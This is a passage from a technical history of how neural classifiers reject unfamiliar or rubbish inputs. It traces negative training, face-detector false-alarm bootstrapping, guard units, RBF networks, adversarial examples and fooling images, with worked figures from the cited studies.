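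The constant works in LeNet-5 because distances grow in every direction away from a code, but it fails with ordinary linear outputs. In the one-dimensional example used earlier, the classes centre on −1 and +1 and the linear scores are $-x$ and $x$. We can add a rubbish class with a constant score of 0 and compare this linear version with a distance version that has penalties $(x+1)^2$ and $(x-1)^2$ and $j = 5$.

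| Input $x$ | Rubbish probability, linear scores | Rubbish probability, distances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.99998 |

With linear scores, the rubbish class is most probable on the border between the other classes and least probable far from the data, which is the opposite of what rejecting unfamiliar inputs requires. Raising the rubbish class's constant score only moves the point at which a growing linear score overtakes it. Distance penalties are also not enough without a rubbish class. The two penalties differ by $4x$, so a softmax over them gives the right-hand class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-4x})$, and it is as confident far from the data as any linear classifier.

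LeNet-5 measures distances between features, so it still needs negative examples, as a deep network with RBF units does, to handle odd shapes whose features are close to a digit's code.

### False alarms as new negatives

LeCun and colleagues also describe how to avoid segmentation by running the recogniser at every position in the image. The recogniser then has to respond to a well-centred character and reject everything else. Face detectors work the same way, and negatives are an even larger problem for them. A photograph contains a huge number of small windows at different positions and sizes, almost none of which holds a face, and the non-faces include everything else that people photograph.

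Sung and Poggio, in *Example-Based Learning for View-Based Human Face Detection* (1994), trained a face detector on negatives taken from its own errors. They started with a small set of non-face windows, trained the detector, ran it on images and added the windows it wrongly classified as faces to the training set. Then they trained it again. Their final set had 4,150 faces and about 43,000 non-faces.

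Rowley, Baluja and Kanade applied the procedure to neural networks in *Neural Network-Based Face Detection* (1998). Their windows measured 20 by 20 pixels, and the training went as follows:

1. Generate 1,000 images of random pixels as the first negatives.
2. Train the network to output 1 for faces and −1 for negatives.
3. Run it over photographs of scenery that contain no faces, and collect the windows with an output above 0.
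4. Choose up to 250 of these at random, add them to the negatives and return to step 2.

The procedure thus starts with random negatives, as in 1989, but relies mainly on the network's own errors once the network can reject the random ones. A typical run selected some 8,000 of the about 146 million windows in the 120 scenery photographs, or one in 18,000. Like the counterexamples found by inversion, each of these windows was a mistake the network made. But nobody had to check them, because the photographs contained no faces and every detection was therefore an error.

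Rowley and colleagues tested the detector on 130 other photographs, which contained 507 faces and about 83 million windows. One network found 91% of the faces and raised 945 false alarms, or about one per 88,000 windows. So it correctly rejected a great many non-faces that it had not been trained on. But it still raised about seven false alarms per photograph, too many for most uses.

To reduce false alarms, Rowley and colleagues trained more than one network, each from different starting weights and with its own collection of false alarms as negative examples. Because they had learned from different negatives, the networks tended to make different mistakes but usually agreed on real faces. A system combining two networks, with simple rules for merging overlapping detections, found 86% of the faces in photographs that nobody had altered to fool it, with 23 false alarms.

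## 1993 to 2002: how well negative training worked, and the rival methods

Apple's engineers and the builders of face detectors trained on the kinds of negatives their systems would meet in use. In the 1995 Kent thesis, Vasconcelos tested whether other negatives would work when a designer cannot collect such examples, by training a digit reader to reject random patterns and then giving it letters. The thesis also compares negative training with several methods that need no negative examples.

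### Random negatives tested on letters

The training set held 1,000 handwritten digits, each a black-and-white image of 16 by 24 pixels. The networks had 384 inputs, 80 hidden units and ten outputs. One network learned only from the digits, while the other also learned to reject random binary patterns generated during training. The test set held 2,000 new digits and 7,800 letters, 300 for each letter.

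Both networks rejected an input unless the highest output exceeded the second highest by a set margin. A wider margin rejects more letters but also more digits.

| Margin | Standard: letters rejected | Standard: digits read correctly | Negative training: letters rejected | Negative training: digits read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 92.0% | 0% | 91.5% |
| 0.15 | 17% | 89.4% | 28% | 87.2% |
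| 0.25 | 25% | 88.2% | 36% | 86.2% |
| 0.35 | 32% | 84.4% | 48% | 80.3% |
| 0.45 | 46% | 80.8% | 56% | 79.4% |
| 0.55 | 48% | 81.3% | 53% | 80.2% |
| 0.65 | 64% | 72.9% | 60% | 78.4% |

With a margin of 0.15, negative training raised the share of letters rejected from 17% to 28% but lowered digit recognition from 89.4% to 87.2%. With a margin of 0.65, it lowered the share of letters rejected from 64% to 60%. Vasconcelos concluded that the benefit was inconsistent and depended on how well the random patterns represented the inputs to be rejected.

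Comparing the networks at the same margin can mislead, because negative training changes the size of the outputs, so the same margin may be stricter for one network than for the other. It is fairer to compare settings with similar digit recognition. The standard network rejected 32% of letters when it read 84.4% of digits, while the negatively trained one rejected 36% and read 86.2%. At stricter settings, the standard network rejected 48% of letters and read 81.3% of digits, while the negatively trained one rejected 53% and read 80.2%. At a margin of 0.65, the negatively trained network rejected four points fewer letters than the standard one but read 5.5 points more digits. By this comparison, negative training brought a small gain at most settings.

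However, the figures are too noisy to show whether random negatives helped a little. When the margin rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the standard network's digit recognition rises from 80.8% to 81.3%. A stricter margin cannot make the same network read more digits correctly, so the rows presumably come from separate training runs. Other standard networks in the thesis also differ from each other by as much as negative training seems to add. One with 20 hidden units rejected 31% of the letters at 86.2% digit recognition, and one with 40 hidden units rejected 37% at 86.4%. The negatively trained network's 36% falls between them.

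Letters are also a hard test for a digit reader. Without context, people can't tell a handwritten O from a zero or an I from a 1. Os and Is make up 600 of the 7,800 letters, so a network that still recognizes zeros and ones can hardly reject more than about 92% of the set. In one run with a margin of 0.25, the standard network accepted 288 of the 300 Os as zeros and 261 of the Zs as 2s. But it also accepted 208 of the Xs as 1s, a mistake that few people would make.

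### The coverage problem

In the thesis's two-dimensional plots, a ring of negative points closed the open class regions, but someone had to look at the plots to decide where to put the ring.

For images, the designer usually knows little or nothing about the inputs that the network should reject. Vasconcelos points out that nothing guarantees the network will reject an input that differs from both the valid classes and the negative examples. The borders the network forms depend on whether the chosen negatives happen to represent the rest of the space. There are $2^{384}$, or about $4 \times 10^{115}$, black-and-white images of 16 by 24 pixels, so a program that generates random patterns will cover almost none of them, however long it runs.

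The thesis also tested inversion, which uses a network's own weights to search for patterns it accepts. Vasconcelos inverted a network trained on machine-printed digits and random negatives. The resulting patterns looked a little more like digits than before, but were still too indistinct for a person to read as numerals. Training on random negatives had therefore not prevented the search from finding rubbish inputs that the network accepted.

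### Guard units

Vasconcelos argued that a practical method should use only the valid classes, since the designer has no reliable sample of anything else. Vasconcelos and Fairhurst had already proposed such a method in *Enhanced reliability of multilayer perceptron networks through controlled pattern rejection* (1993), adding a guard unit for each class to check whether an input resembles that class at all.

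The weights $w_i$ of a guard unit are the average of all training images of class $i$. The ordinary network first chooses a class, and the guard unit for that class then accepts or rejects the choice. The thesis describes two versions of the check. The linear version accepts an image $x$ if

$$x \cdot w_i \ge w_i \cdot w_i - \rho$$

where $\rho$ sets how much deviation to allow. The Euclidean version accepts it if the distance $\lVert x - w_i \rVert$ is below a threshold.

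The linear check's weakness is that extra ink can never lower the score. Suppose the average image of a class has 100 pixels at 0.9 and the rest at 0, so $w_i \cdot w_i$ is 81. A typical digit with 90 of those pixels on scores 81, and an entirely black image scores 90, so the black image passes whatever the value of $\rho$. The Euclidean check also penalizes ink in the wrong places, so the squared distance is 9 for the typical digit and 285 for the black image.

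Inverting a network with linear guard units gave patterns much closer to real digits. Vasconcelos measured this with the product $x \cdot w_i$. For machine-printed digits, the inverted patterns averaged 142 with guard units and 47 without them, while the class averages scored 222. This measure favours the guard units because they accept a pattern only if its product is within 100 of the class average's, so a large improvement was bound to appear.

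A single average describes a class poorly when people write the digit in several ways. A later version grouped each class's training images into clusters and gave each cluster its own guard unit with a Euclidean check, which produced about 20 units per class. Each unit's threshold was 2% above the largest distance at which it had to accept a training digit.

Vasconcelos tested this system on 5,000 random patterns. With no margin on the outputs, the guard units rejected 99% of the patterns, and the system still read 89.4% of digits correctly. The same network without guard units needed a margin of 0.65 to reject 88%, and it then read only 74.3% of digits correctly. But the guard units rejected only 28% of letters, which share the strokes and density of digits. A method can therefore reject almost all random patterns and still accept most inputs that resemble digits.

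### Local units and density estimates

Guard units leave the ordinary network as it is. Another approach is to change the network's own units so that each responds to a smaller part of the input space. Vasconcelos replaced the sigmoid with a Gaussian:

$$a = e^{-s^2/c^2}$$

where $s$ is the unit's weighted sum and $c$ sets the width of the curve. A Gaussian unit has a high output only in a band around its hyperplane, not everywhere on one side. Because the band has two edges but no ends, a closed region needs several bands that cross. Backpropagation still works with such units, but the slope of the Gaussian is almost zero far from the middle, where a unit would stop learning. Vasconcelos prevented this by adding a small constant to the slope.

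The plots showed that Gaussian units do not always close the regions. In one two-class problem, every active hidden unit detected the second class and the network assigned everything else to the first, so the first class's region stayed open. With nine classes, most regions closed.

Another variant keeps the sigmoid and adds direct connections from every pixel to every output. During training, these connections came to resemble rough templates of the digits, so each output depended partly on how well the whole image matched a template. *Efficient detection of spurious inputs for improving the robustness of MLP networks* compares both variants with negative training.

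The thesis also tests RBF networks, whose hidden units respond only near a centre. Far from every centre, the hidden outputs are close to zero, so each class output depends only on its constant term. Vasconcelos built a two-class network to show what can go wrong, with constants of 1.13 and −0.96. Sigmoid outputs turn these into 0.76 and 0.28, so the first class has the higher output everywhere far from the data. This did not happen in the digit experiments, but ordinary training does not rule it out.

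One proposed remedy was to add a rejection class trained on a single case where all hidden outputs are low. Every distant input produces nearly the same hidden outputs, so one kind of negative example can represent them all. This avoids the coverage problem for distant inputs, but it doesn't help the network reject a letter O, which lies close to the centres for zeros.

A density estimate does without class outputs when it decides whether to reject. Vasconcelos cites Bishop's *Novelty detection and neural network validation* (1994), which estimates the density of the training data with Parzen windows. This technique places a small bell curve on each of the $N$ training examples $x_n$ and averages them:

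$$p(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{(2\pi\sigma^2)^{d/2}}\, e^{-\lVert x - x_n\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $\sigma$ is the width of each curve. The system rejects $x$ if $p(x)$ is below a threshold. For black-and-white images, the squared distance is the number of pixels that differ. If $\sigma^2$ is 10, a stored digit that differs from the input in 40 pixels contributes $e^{-2}$, or 0.14 of its maximum, and one that differs in 150 pixels contributes 0.0006. The designer still has to choose $\sigma$ and the threshold. If the curves are too narrow, the system rejects digits in new handwriting, and if they are too wide, it accepts letters.

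Most of the methods were tested on letters in the same way. For each network, the table gives the results with digit recognition rates closest to 86% and 80%.

| Network | Hidden units | Letters rejected near 86% (digits read) | Letters rejected near 80% (digits read) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20 | 31% (86.2%) | 48% (80.5%) |
| Standard | 40 | 37% (86.4%) | 57% (80.9%) |
| Standard | 80 | 32% (84.4%) | 46% (80.8%) |
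| Negative training | 80 | 36% (86.2%) | 53% (80.2%) |
| Guard units, clustered | 20, plus 200 guard units | 41% (86.7%) | 57% (79.2%) |
| Direct connections | 80 | 42% (85.7%) | 62% (78.4%) |
| Gaussian units | 80 | 44% (86.7%) | 65% (77.6%) |
| RBF | 1,000 | 44% (85.7%) | 63% (80.3%) |

The Gaussian and RBF networks did best, though their lead over the standard network with 40 hidden units was only six to eight points. The Gaussian network had 80 hidden units, and the RBF network had one for each training digit. Vasconcelos also tried RBF networks with 100 and 500 units, but they recognized digits too poorly to be competitive.

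In this experiment, methods that used no negatives rejected more letters than training on random negatives did. All of them still accepted more than half of the letters when they read about 86% of the digits. Closing a region far from the data rejects few additional letters, because most letters lie close to the digits.

### Retraining on inputs rejected during use

A reader in service receives real unfamiliar inputs, which might make better negatives than random patterns. But nobody labels them. Vasconcelos proposed letting the network's own doubts supply the labels:

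1. The network classifies an input and accepts it if the highest output exceeds the others by the required margin.
2. If the network rejects the input and the two highest outputs differ by less than 0.15, the program assumes that the input is not a digit.
3. The program retrains the network to give zero on every output for this input. It mixes in some of the original training digits so that the network does not forget them.

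The test used 2,000 digits and 2,600 letters, with a margin of 0.15. In one pass through them, retraining raised the share of letters rejected from 17% to 32% and digit recognition from 88.1% to 89.4%. The network had not seen any of the letters before classifying them, so this is reasonable evidence that learning from some letters helps a network reject others. In the earlier experiment, random negatives had raised letter rejection to 28% but lowered digit recognition by two points. Retraining also helped other networks. For one with Gaussian units, a single pass raised letter rejection from 34% to 47%.

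After fifteen passes over the same test set, the standard network rejected 68% of the letters and recognised 84.2% of the digits. The 68% is much weaker evidence, because by the last pass the network had already processed every letter 14 times and trained on many of them, so some of the improvement is probably memorisation. Only a new set of letters could show how much. Vasconcelos acknowledged that inputs do not repeat like this in real use and treated the later passes mainly as a check on how far digit recognition would fall.

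More than half of the inputs in this test were letters, which also makes the method look better. Before retraining, the network rejected about 6.6% of the digits (132) and 17% of the letters (442), so nearly a quarter of the supposed negatives were real digits. If only one input in 100 were not a digit, the same rejection rates would make about 97% of the supposed negatives real digits. Mixing the original digits into the retraining would limit the damage, but the network would still mostly learn to reject untidy handwriting.

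Vasconcelos suggested using two copies of the network as a safeguard. One processes the inputs while the other retrains, and the new weights replace the old ones only if the retrained copy still performs well on a set of test digits. This protects digit recognition but does not correct the labels.

The method also uses an input as a negative only if the network classifies it with low confidence. If the network classifies an X as a 1 with high confidence, the program never uses that X as a negative, so the error disappears only if training on similar inputs happens to move the border. The face detectors, by contrast, learned from their confident mistakes.

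### How many hidden units a closed region needs

Gori and Scarselli, whose 1998 proof appeared in the opening section, showed that a sigmoid network needs more hidden units than inputs before it can close a region. The two-dimensional case makes this plausible. Each hidden unit contributes one straight border, and enclosing a region takes at least three, as in a triangle. In three dimensions a closed shape with flat sides needs at least four faces, and in $n$ dimensions it needs at least $n+1$.

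The region stays open when there are fewer hidden units than inputs, because an input can then move any distance in some directions without changing any hidden unit. For example, if a network's only hidden unit adds two inputs with weights of 1, the inputs (0.5, 0.5) and (100, −99) both give a sum of 1, so the network cannot distinguish them. With 384 inputs and 80 hidden units, there are at least 304 independent directions of this kind.

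This applies to the standard and negatively trained digit readers in the thesis. Even a perfect collection of negatives could not have closed their regions, because that takes at least 385 hidden units. Closing a region in two dimensions takes only three, so the closed regions in the two-dimensional plots did not show what negative training would do for images.

The theorem is less damaging than it sounds because pixel values are limited. An image cannot contain a pixel at 100 or −99, so a region that is open in theory may contain few actual images that the network should reject. A closed region may also be large enough to hold every possible image. Whether the regions are open or closed therefore does not by itself determine whether these networks can reject reliably.

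Gori and Scarselli compared these networks with the autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input through a hidden layer with fewer units than the input. The system accepts an input if the reproduction is close enough to it. Scarselli explains that the accepted region of such a network is always bounded. With sigmoid hidden units, the hidden outputs stay between 0 and 1, which confines the reproduction to a bounded range, so the error must grow as the input moves further away from that range.

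Scarselli recommends autoencoders for verification, which means confirming that an input belongs to one class, such as genuine five-euro banknotes. An autoencoder can learn from the notes alone, which is useful because nobody can collect every kind of image that is not a five-euro note. But the region it accepts, even if bounded, may still include invalid inputs. According to Vasconcelos, in practical tests by Japkowicz and colleagues in 1995, an autoencoder still needed negative examples to separate valid inputs from the rest.

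For an ordinary network, the theorem suggests adding hidden units along with the negatives. *Neural networks with enhanced outlier rejection ability for off-line handwritten word recognition* (*Pattern Recognition*, 2002) found that combining outlier training with extra hidden units improved rejection.

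## 2014: adversarial examples and the return of the rubbish class

The digit readers of the 1990s often failed on inputs that belonged to no class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that networks also fail on inputs almost identical to ones they classify correctly. They searched for a small change that would make a network misclassify an image, and called the altered images adversarial examples. On ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, people could not see the changes. Networks with a different design or different training data also misclassified many of the altered images. Goodfellow (2018) notes that Battista Biggio and colleagues discovered similar attacks at about the same time.

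Like the inversion of 1989, the search used the gradient with respect to the pixels, but it started from a real image rather than a random pattern and kept the change small.

### Many small changes in the same direction

One early explanation was that deep networks are extremely non-linear, so that tiny changes have erratic effects. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks are too linear. Their argument starts with a single weighted sum. If an attacker adds a change $\eta$ to an input $x$, a unit with weights $w$ computes

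$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$$

Suppose no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. The sum then rises most if the attacker adds $\epsilon$ to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts $\epsilon$ from every pixel with a negative one:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(w)$$

With $n$ pixels and weights of average magnitude $m$, the sum rises by $\epsilon m n$. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

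For example, suppose a linear classifier separates two digits in images of 784 pixels, and all its weights are 0.1 or −0.1. An image has a score of 2 for the correct digit, which a sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.88. Changing each pixel by 0.05 in whichever direction lowers the score reduces it by 0.05 × 0.1 × 784 = 3.92, to −1.92, and the probability of the correct digit falls to 0.13. If each pixel instead goes up or down by 0.05 at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by only 0.05 × 0.1 × 28 = 0.14. A classifier can therefore withstand random noise and still fail against a deliberate change of the same size.

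In a network with several layers, the gradient of the loss takes the place of the weights. If $J$ is the loss for an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, the attack is

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one backward pass, while the 2013 search required solving a slow optimisation problem for each image.

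They tested it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon = 0.25$. The main network used maxout units, each of which outputs the largest of several weighted sums. It misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Softmax regression, which has no hidden layer, misclassified 99.9%. Unlike the changes to the ImageNet photographs, these changes are easy to see, because $\epsilon$ is a quarter of the range from black to white, but people can still read the digits.

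Attacks that take a single step along the gradient rely on the network behaving almost linearly over that distance, so their success supports the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues also varied $\epsilon$ for one image of a 4 and found that the raw class scores changed in nearly straight lines. The network gave wrong answers over a wide range of $\epsilon$ rather than in small isolated pockets.

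Linear behaviour also explains much of the transfer of adversarial examples between models. When the maxout network and softmax regression both misclassified a digit altered to fool the maxout network, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and an RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linear behaviour may not account for all the shared mistakes.

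### Inputs with a correct class and inputs with none

A classifier should label an altered 4 as "4", because it is still a 4, but should reject a rubbish input, which has no correct class. Goodfellow's later post *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* argued that refusing to process an adversarial example is better than misclassifying it but not good enough. An attacker such as a spammer could still gain from inputs the system refuses to classify, and people can classify these inputs correctly.

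The linear explanation applies to both failures. As $\epsilon$ grows, the altered 4 eventually stops looking like a digit, but the class scores keep changing linearly and become more extreme. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected the network to classify almost any point far from the data with high confidence, so that finding such rubbish inputs would not require a search.

They tested this by drawing each pixel of an image independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They made 10,000 such images for the digit classifiers and 1,000 for a network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 0.5.

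| Classifier | Training data | Errors on noise | Average confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with separate sigmoids | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | – |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

Separate sigmoids could have given every digit a low probability, but they still failed on two thirds of the images, so the softmax is only part of the problem. The results also fit Lee's 1991 comparison, in which an RBF network rejected random shapes and a backpropagation network did not.

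About two thirds of the pixel values in these images are below 0 or above 1, so a program could reject the images just by checking the range of the pixels. The square root of the sum of squared pixels, the measure of size that matters for a linear model, is about 28, compared with 12.5 for a digit with a fifth of its pixels fully on. The error rates may therefore be higher than they would be for noise that a camera or scanner could produce.

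The errors were concentrated in a few classes. Of the noise images they accepted, the maxout digit network labelled 45.3% as 5s and none as 8s, and the CIFAR-10 network labelled 49.7% as frogs. To get noise classified as a particular class, Goodfellow and colleagues moved a noise image one step along the gradient of that class's probability. On CIFAR-10 this worked 75.3% of the time on average, and least often for airplanes, at 24.7%.

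They then trained a maxout network on the noise, much as Linden and Kindermann had proposed in 1989. Its error on new noise images fell to zero, and it classified digits as well as before. But when they moved a noise image one step with the fast gradient sign method, the result could still fool the network.

A calculation suggests why training on noise had not prepared the network for this attack. The attack moves all 784 pixels by $\epsilon$, so with the $\epsilon$ of 0.25 used in the tests on digits, the image moves a distance of 0.25 × √784 = 7. Along any fixed direction, the noise images follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and fewer than one in 700 billion lies 7 or more beyond the mean in that direction. Training on noise would practically never include an image that far along the direction the attacker chose. This is the hardest form of the coverage problem, because a network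 can reject any number of new random negatives and still fail on one found with the gradient.

Training on noise did not significantly reduce the error on clean digits either, so a designer who wants only higher accuracy has no reason to do it.

Goodfellow and colleagues describe an extra, constant output for the rubbish class as the traditional remedy. The final PDF of *Explaining and Harnessing* has a question mark in place of the citation, but another version has "LeCun+98", the 1998 paper on LeNet-5. They are therefore crediting the constant output that LeCun and colleagues used with distance outputs, not the earlier practice of training on negative examples.

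### Evolved fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for rubbish inputs with an evolutionary algorithm, which needs the network's outputs but not its gradients. Their program stored the highest-scoring image so far for each class. It repeatedly picked one of these images, altered it at random and ran the result through the network. The new image replaced the stored image for any class in which it scored higher, so an altered copy of one class's image could become the highest-scoring image for another.

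They represented images in two ways. In the direct one, every pixel could change independently, which gave images like television static. In the indirect one, a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) computed each pixel's brightness or colour from its position, and evolution changed the CPPN instead of the pixels. Because its units include sine and Gaussian functions, a CPPN tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns.

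On a version of LeNet trained on MNIST, both methods produced images that no person would recognise as digits but that the network classified with a median confidence of 99.99% after 200 generations. Fooling a network trained on ImageNet was harder. After 20,000 generations, the static had a median confidence of only 21.6% over the 1,000 classes, although the program found images with at least 99% confidence for 45 classes. The CPPN images reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 generations. The network's median confidence was 86.7% on real photographs that it classified correctly, so no confidence threshold could have rejected most of the CPPN images without also rejecting many of these photographs.

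Many of the CPPN images contained features typical of their class. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues reasoned that evolution needs to produce only the features that distinguish a class from the others, not everything a member of the class should have. When they removed some copies of a repeated pattern, the network's confidence often fell slightly, which suggests that it added up evidence from local features regardless of how they fit together.

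Goodfellow and colleagues considered the evolutionary search unnecessary, at least outside ImageNet, because noise and one gradient step were enough. They thought the patterns in the fooling images came from the search method and were not needed to fool the network. But the evolved images, whose pixels stayed within the normal range, rule out excessive brightness as an explanation for the high confidence in the noise results.

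Averaging several networks did not solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against the average of three ImageNet networks and still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 classes. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve maxout networks, and this ensemble misclassified 91.1% of digits altered to fool all twelve together. Combining networks had worked much better for the face detectors of the 1990s, but their false alarms came from ordinary photographs, and nobody had searched for a window that would fool all the combined networks.

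Nguyen and colleagues suggested that modeling the density of the inputs might help, because a fooling image could have a high class probability but a very low density. Bishop's 1994 work on novelty detection took this approach. Nguyen and colleagues could not test it on ImageNet because the density models of the time did not scale to such large images. Goodfellow and colleagues did test a classifier that also models its inputs, a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, and it misclassified 97.5% of altered digits. This is evidence against relying on such a model to classify correctly, but the test did not measure whether a density threshold would have rejected the altered digits.

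### Retraining with a class for fooling images

Fooling images are negative examples that come with a label, so Nguyen and colleagues tried adding them to the training set:

1. They evolved CPPN images that fooled the current network.
2. They added a sample of these to the training set as an extra class, taking half from the first generation of each evolutionary run and half from the last.
3. They trained a new network on the enlarged set.
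4. They evolved new images against the new network.

On MNIST they added 6,000 fooling images in the first round, about as many as there are of each digit, and 1,000 more in each later round. This produced fifteen networks, including the original.

| Network | Training images | Error on digits | Median confidence of new fooling images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 0.94% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 66,000 | 0.87% | 97.42% |
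| 4 | 68,000 | 0.83% | 72.52% |
| 7 | 71,000 | 0.98% | 76.13% |
| 8 | 72,000 | 1.01% | 99.96% |
| 15 | 79,000 | 0.95% | 99.15% |

Fooling images were harder to evolve against the fourth and seventh networks, but the difficulty did not last, and the median confidence was above 97% for all the other networks. By the end, fooling images made up almost a quarter of the training set, and evolution could still produce new ones within 200 generations.

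A similar cycle had improved the face detectors of the 1990s, but their test photographs did not change in response to the training. Here, the search started again after each round and only had to find a part of the input space that the negatives had missed. Nguyen and colleagues report that retraining taught the networks to reject the old fooling images. The rejection class did not make digit recognition noticeably worse, but it gave little protection against a new search.

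The result was different on ImageNet, where Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class, about seven times as many images as in an ordinary class. After one round of retraining, the network's median confidence on new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while its error on real photographs stayed at 42.6%. Retraining without the extra class being larger than the others did not prevent fooling. On MNIST, giving the extra class more images made no difference.

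Their explanation was that a network can distinguish CPPN images from photographs more easily than from handwritten digits. To check what the retrained network had learned, they gave it 70 CPPN images from Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by choosing the ones they like. Unlike the fooling images, these pictures looked like objects. The network assigned 45 of them, or 64%, to the extra class. It had therefore learned to recognise something common to CPPN images, whether or not a person could see an object in them.

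The network did generalise to new negatives, but only to those from the same generator. The second search on ImageNet also used CPPNs, so its images shared the CPPN style. The result is little evidence of how the network would handle static, or images found by following the gradient. Nguyen and colleagues had used the gradient to reach 99.99% confidence on an ordinary ImageNet network, starting from the average training image and a little noise. An attacker who can choose the generator would pick one that was not used to make the negatives.

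### Adversarial training

For adversarial examples, both groups of researchers who studied them in 2013 and 2014 used a different kind of training. They added the altered images to the training set with their original labels, so that an altered 4 remained an example of a 4. Szegedy and colleagues lowered the test error of a small digit network in this way to below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a similar network without it, but their search was too slow for large experiments. With the fast gradient sign method, Goodfellow and colleagues could create new adversarial examples at every training step. They minimised

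$$\alpha\, J(x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, J\big(x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)),\, y\big)$$

where $\alpha$ divides the weight between the clean image and its altered copy. The label $y$ is the same in both terms. With a rejection class, the second term would have the label "none of the valid classes" instead, and the network would learn to refuse a digit that a person can read.

This training reduced the maxout network's error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error on clean digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, whereas training on rubbish noise had not lowered it. Its average confidence on the altered digits it still misclassified was 81.4%, so a confidence threshold would have caught few of these errors.

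As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained two more networks with random changes of up to $\epsilon$ to each pixel. These misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the adversarial digits, about as many as the network with no special training. Random changes helped so little because they mostly cancel, as the worked sum above shows, and so rarely produce a difficult example. Using the gradient to choose the worst change finds hard examples, as collecting false alarms did for the face detectors, but it finds new ones at every training step as the network changes.

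Adversarial training is an easier task than training a network to reject rubbish, because it covers only a small box around each training image and takes the label from that image. Rubbish inputs can be anywhere outside these boxes. Even so, the 17.9% was measured against the one-step attack used in training, not against a stronger search inside the same box.

### Why RBF networks did not take over

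The RBF network was the only model that rejected all the noise, and it also responded better to adversarial examples. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in these mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. A confidence threshold could therefore have rejected nearly all of these mistakes.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain that RBF units generalise poorly because they do not tolerate ordinary changes to an image. Suppose a unit's centre is a 1 drawn as an upright bar of 40 pixels, two pixels wide. Moving the bar two pixels to the right changes 80 pixels. A blank image differs from the centre in only 40, so the unit responds more strongly to the blank image than to the shifted 1.

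Earlier layers can remove such differences before an RBF layer measures the distance, as in LeNet-5. But when Goodfellow and colleagues tried deep RBF networks and related designs, every model that resisted adversarial changes had a high error even on its training data. Exponential units also learn very little from distant examples, as Vasconcelos had already found with Gaussian units. The slope of $e^{-r^2}$ has a magnitude of 0.74 at a distance of 1 and about $10^{-10}$ at a distance of 5. According to Habib Zadeh and colleagues, LeNet-5 needed several tricks to keep its gradients from vanishing, and later designers switched to a softmax partly because it trained without them.

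In 2018 Habib Zadeh and colleagues avoided the flat exponentials by training on the distances themselves. If $d_j$ is the distance to class $j$ and $y$ is the correct class, their loss for one image is

$$d_y + \sum_{j \neq y} \max(0, \lambda - d_j)$$

The first term draws the image towards its own class, and the second pushes it away from every other class closer than $\lambda$. If $\lambda = 10$ and the image is at a distance of 2 from the correct class and 4 and 15 from two others, the loss is 2 + 6 + 0 = 8. After training, the system rejects an image if its distance to the nearest class exceeds a threshold.

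Without rejection, the best version trained with this loss classified 99.22% of the MNIST test digits correctly, compared with 99.06% for an ordinary convolutional network with the same earlier layers. Habib Zadeh and colleagues then attacked 100 test digits, trying to get each one classified as each of the other nine digits. They set the rejection threshold so that the RBF network still classified either 98% or 95% of clean digits correctly. The table gives the average number of successful attempts out of nine per digit.

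| Network | One-step attack | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.80 | 1.03 |
| Ordinary, trained with noise | 2.18 | 1.16 |
| RBF, 98% of digits read | 0.79 | 3.93 |
| RBF, 95% of digits read | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| RBF, trained with noise, 98% of digits read | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| RBF, trained with noise, 95% of digits read | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The noise in this table is a random change to each training digit, whose label stayed the same. It helped the RBF network considerably but not the ordinary one. The iterative attack takes many small gradient steps. Without noise, it succeeded more often against the RBF network at the 98% setting than against the ordinary network, but it needed larger changes.

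The low figures for the ordinary network also suggest that these attacks were weak. L-BFGS, the slower search from 2013, often succeeded against both kinds of network. Starting from digits, it changed the pixels by an average of 0.116 (root mean square) to fool the noise-trained RBF network at the 98% setting, and by 0.075 to fool the noise-trained ordinary network.

L-BFGS also turned noise images into accepted digits, with a change of 0.089 for the RBF network and 0.010 for the ordinary one. Habib Zadeh and colleagues report that a careful viewer may even see a faint outline of the target digit in the images altered to fool the RBF network. If so, some of these images were no longer pure rubbish, and the search had to move towards a real digit to succeed. The team tested only on MNIST and did not train on any negative examples, although their method includes a loss for them.

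## 2017 to 2026: an extra class for adversarial inputs

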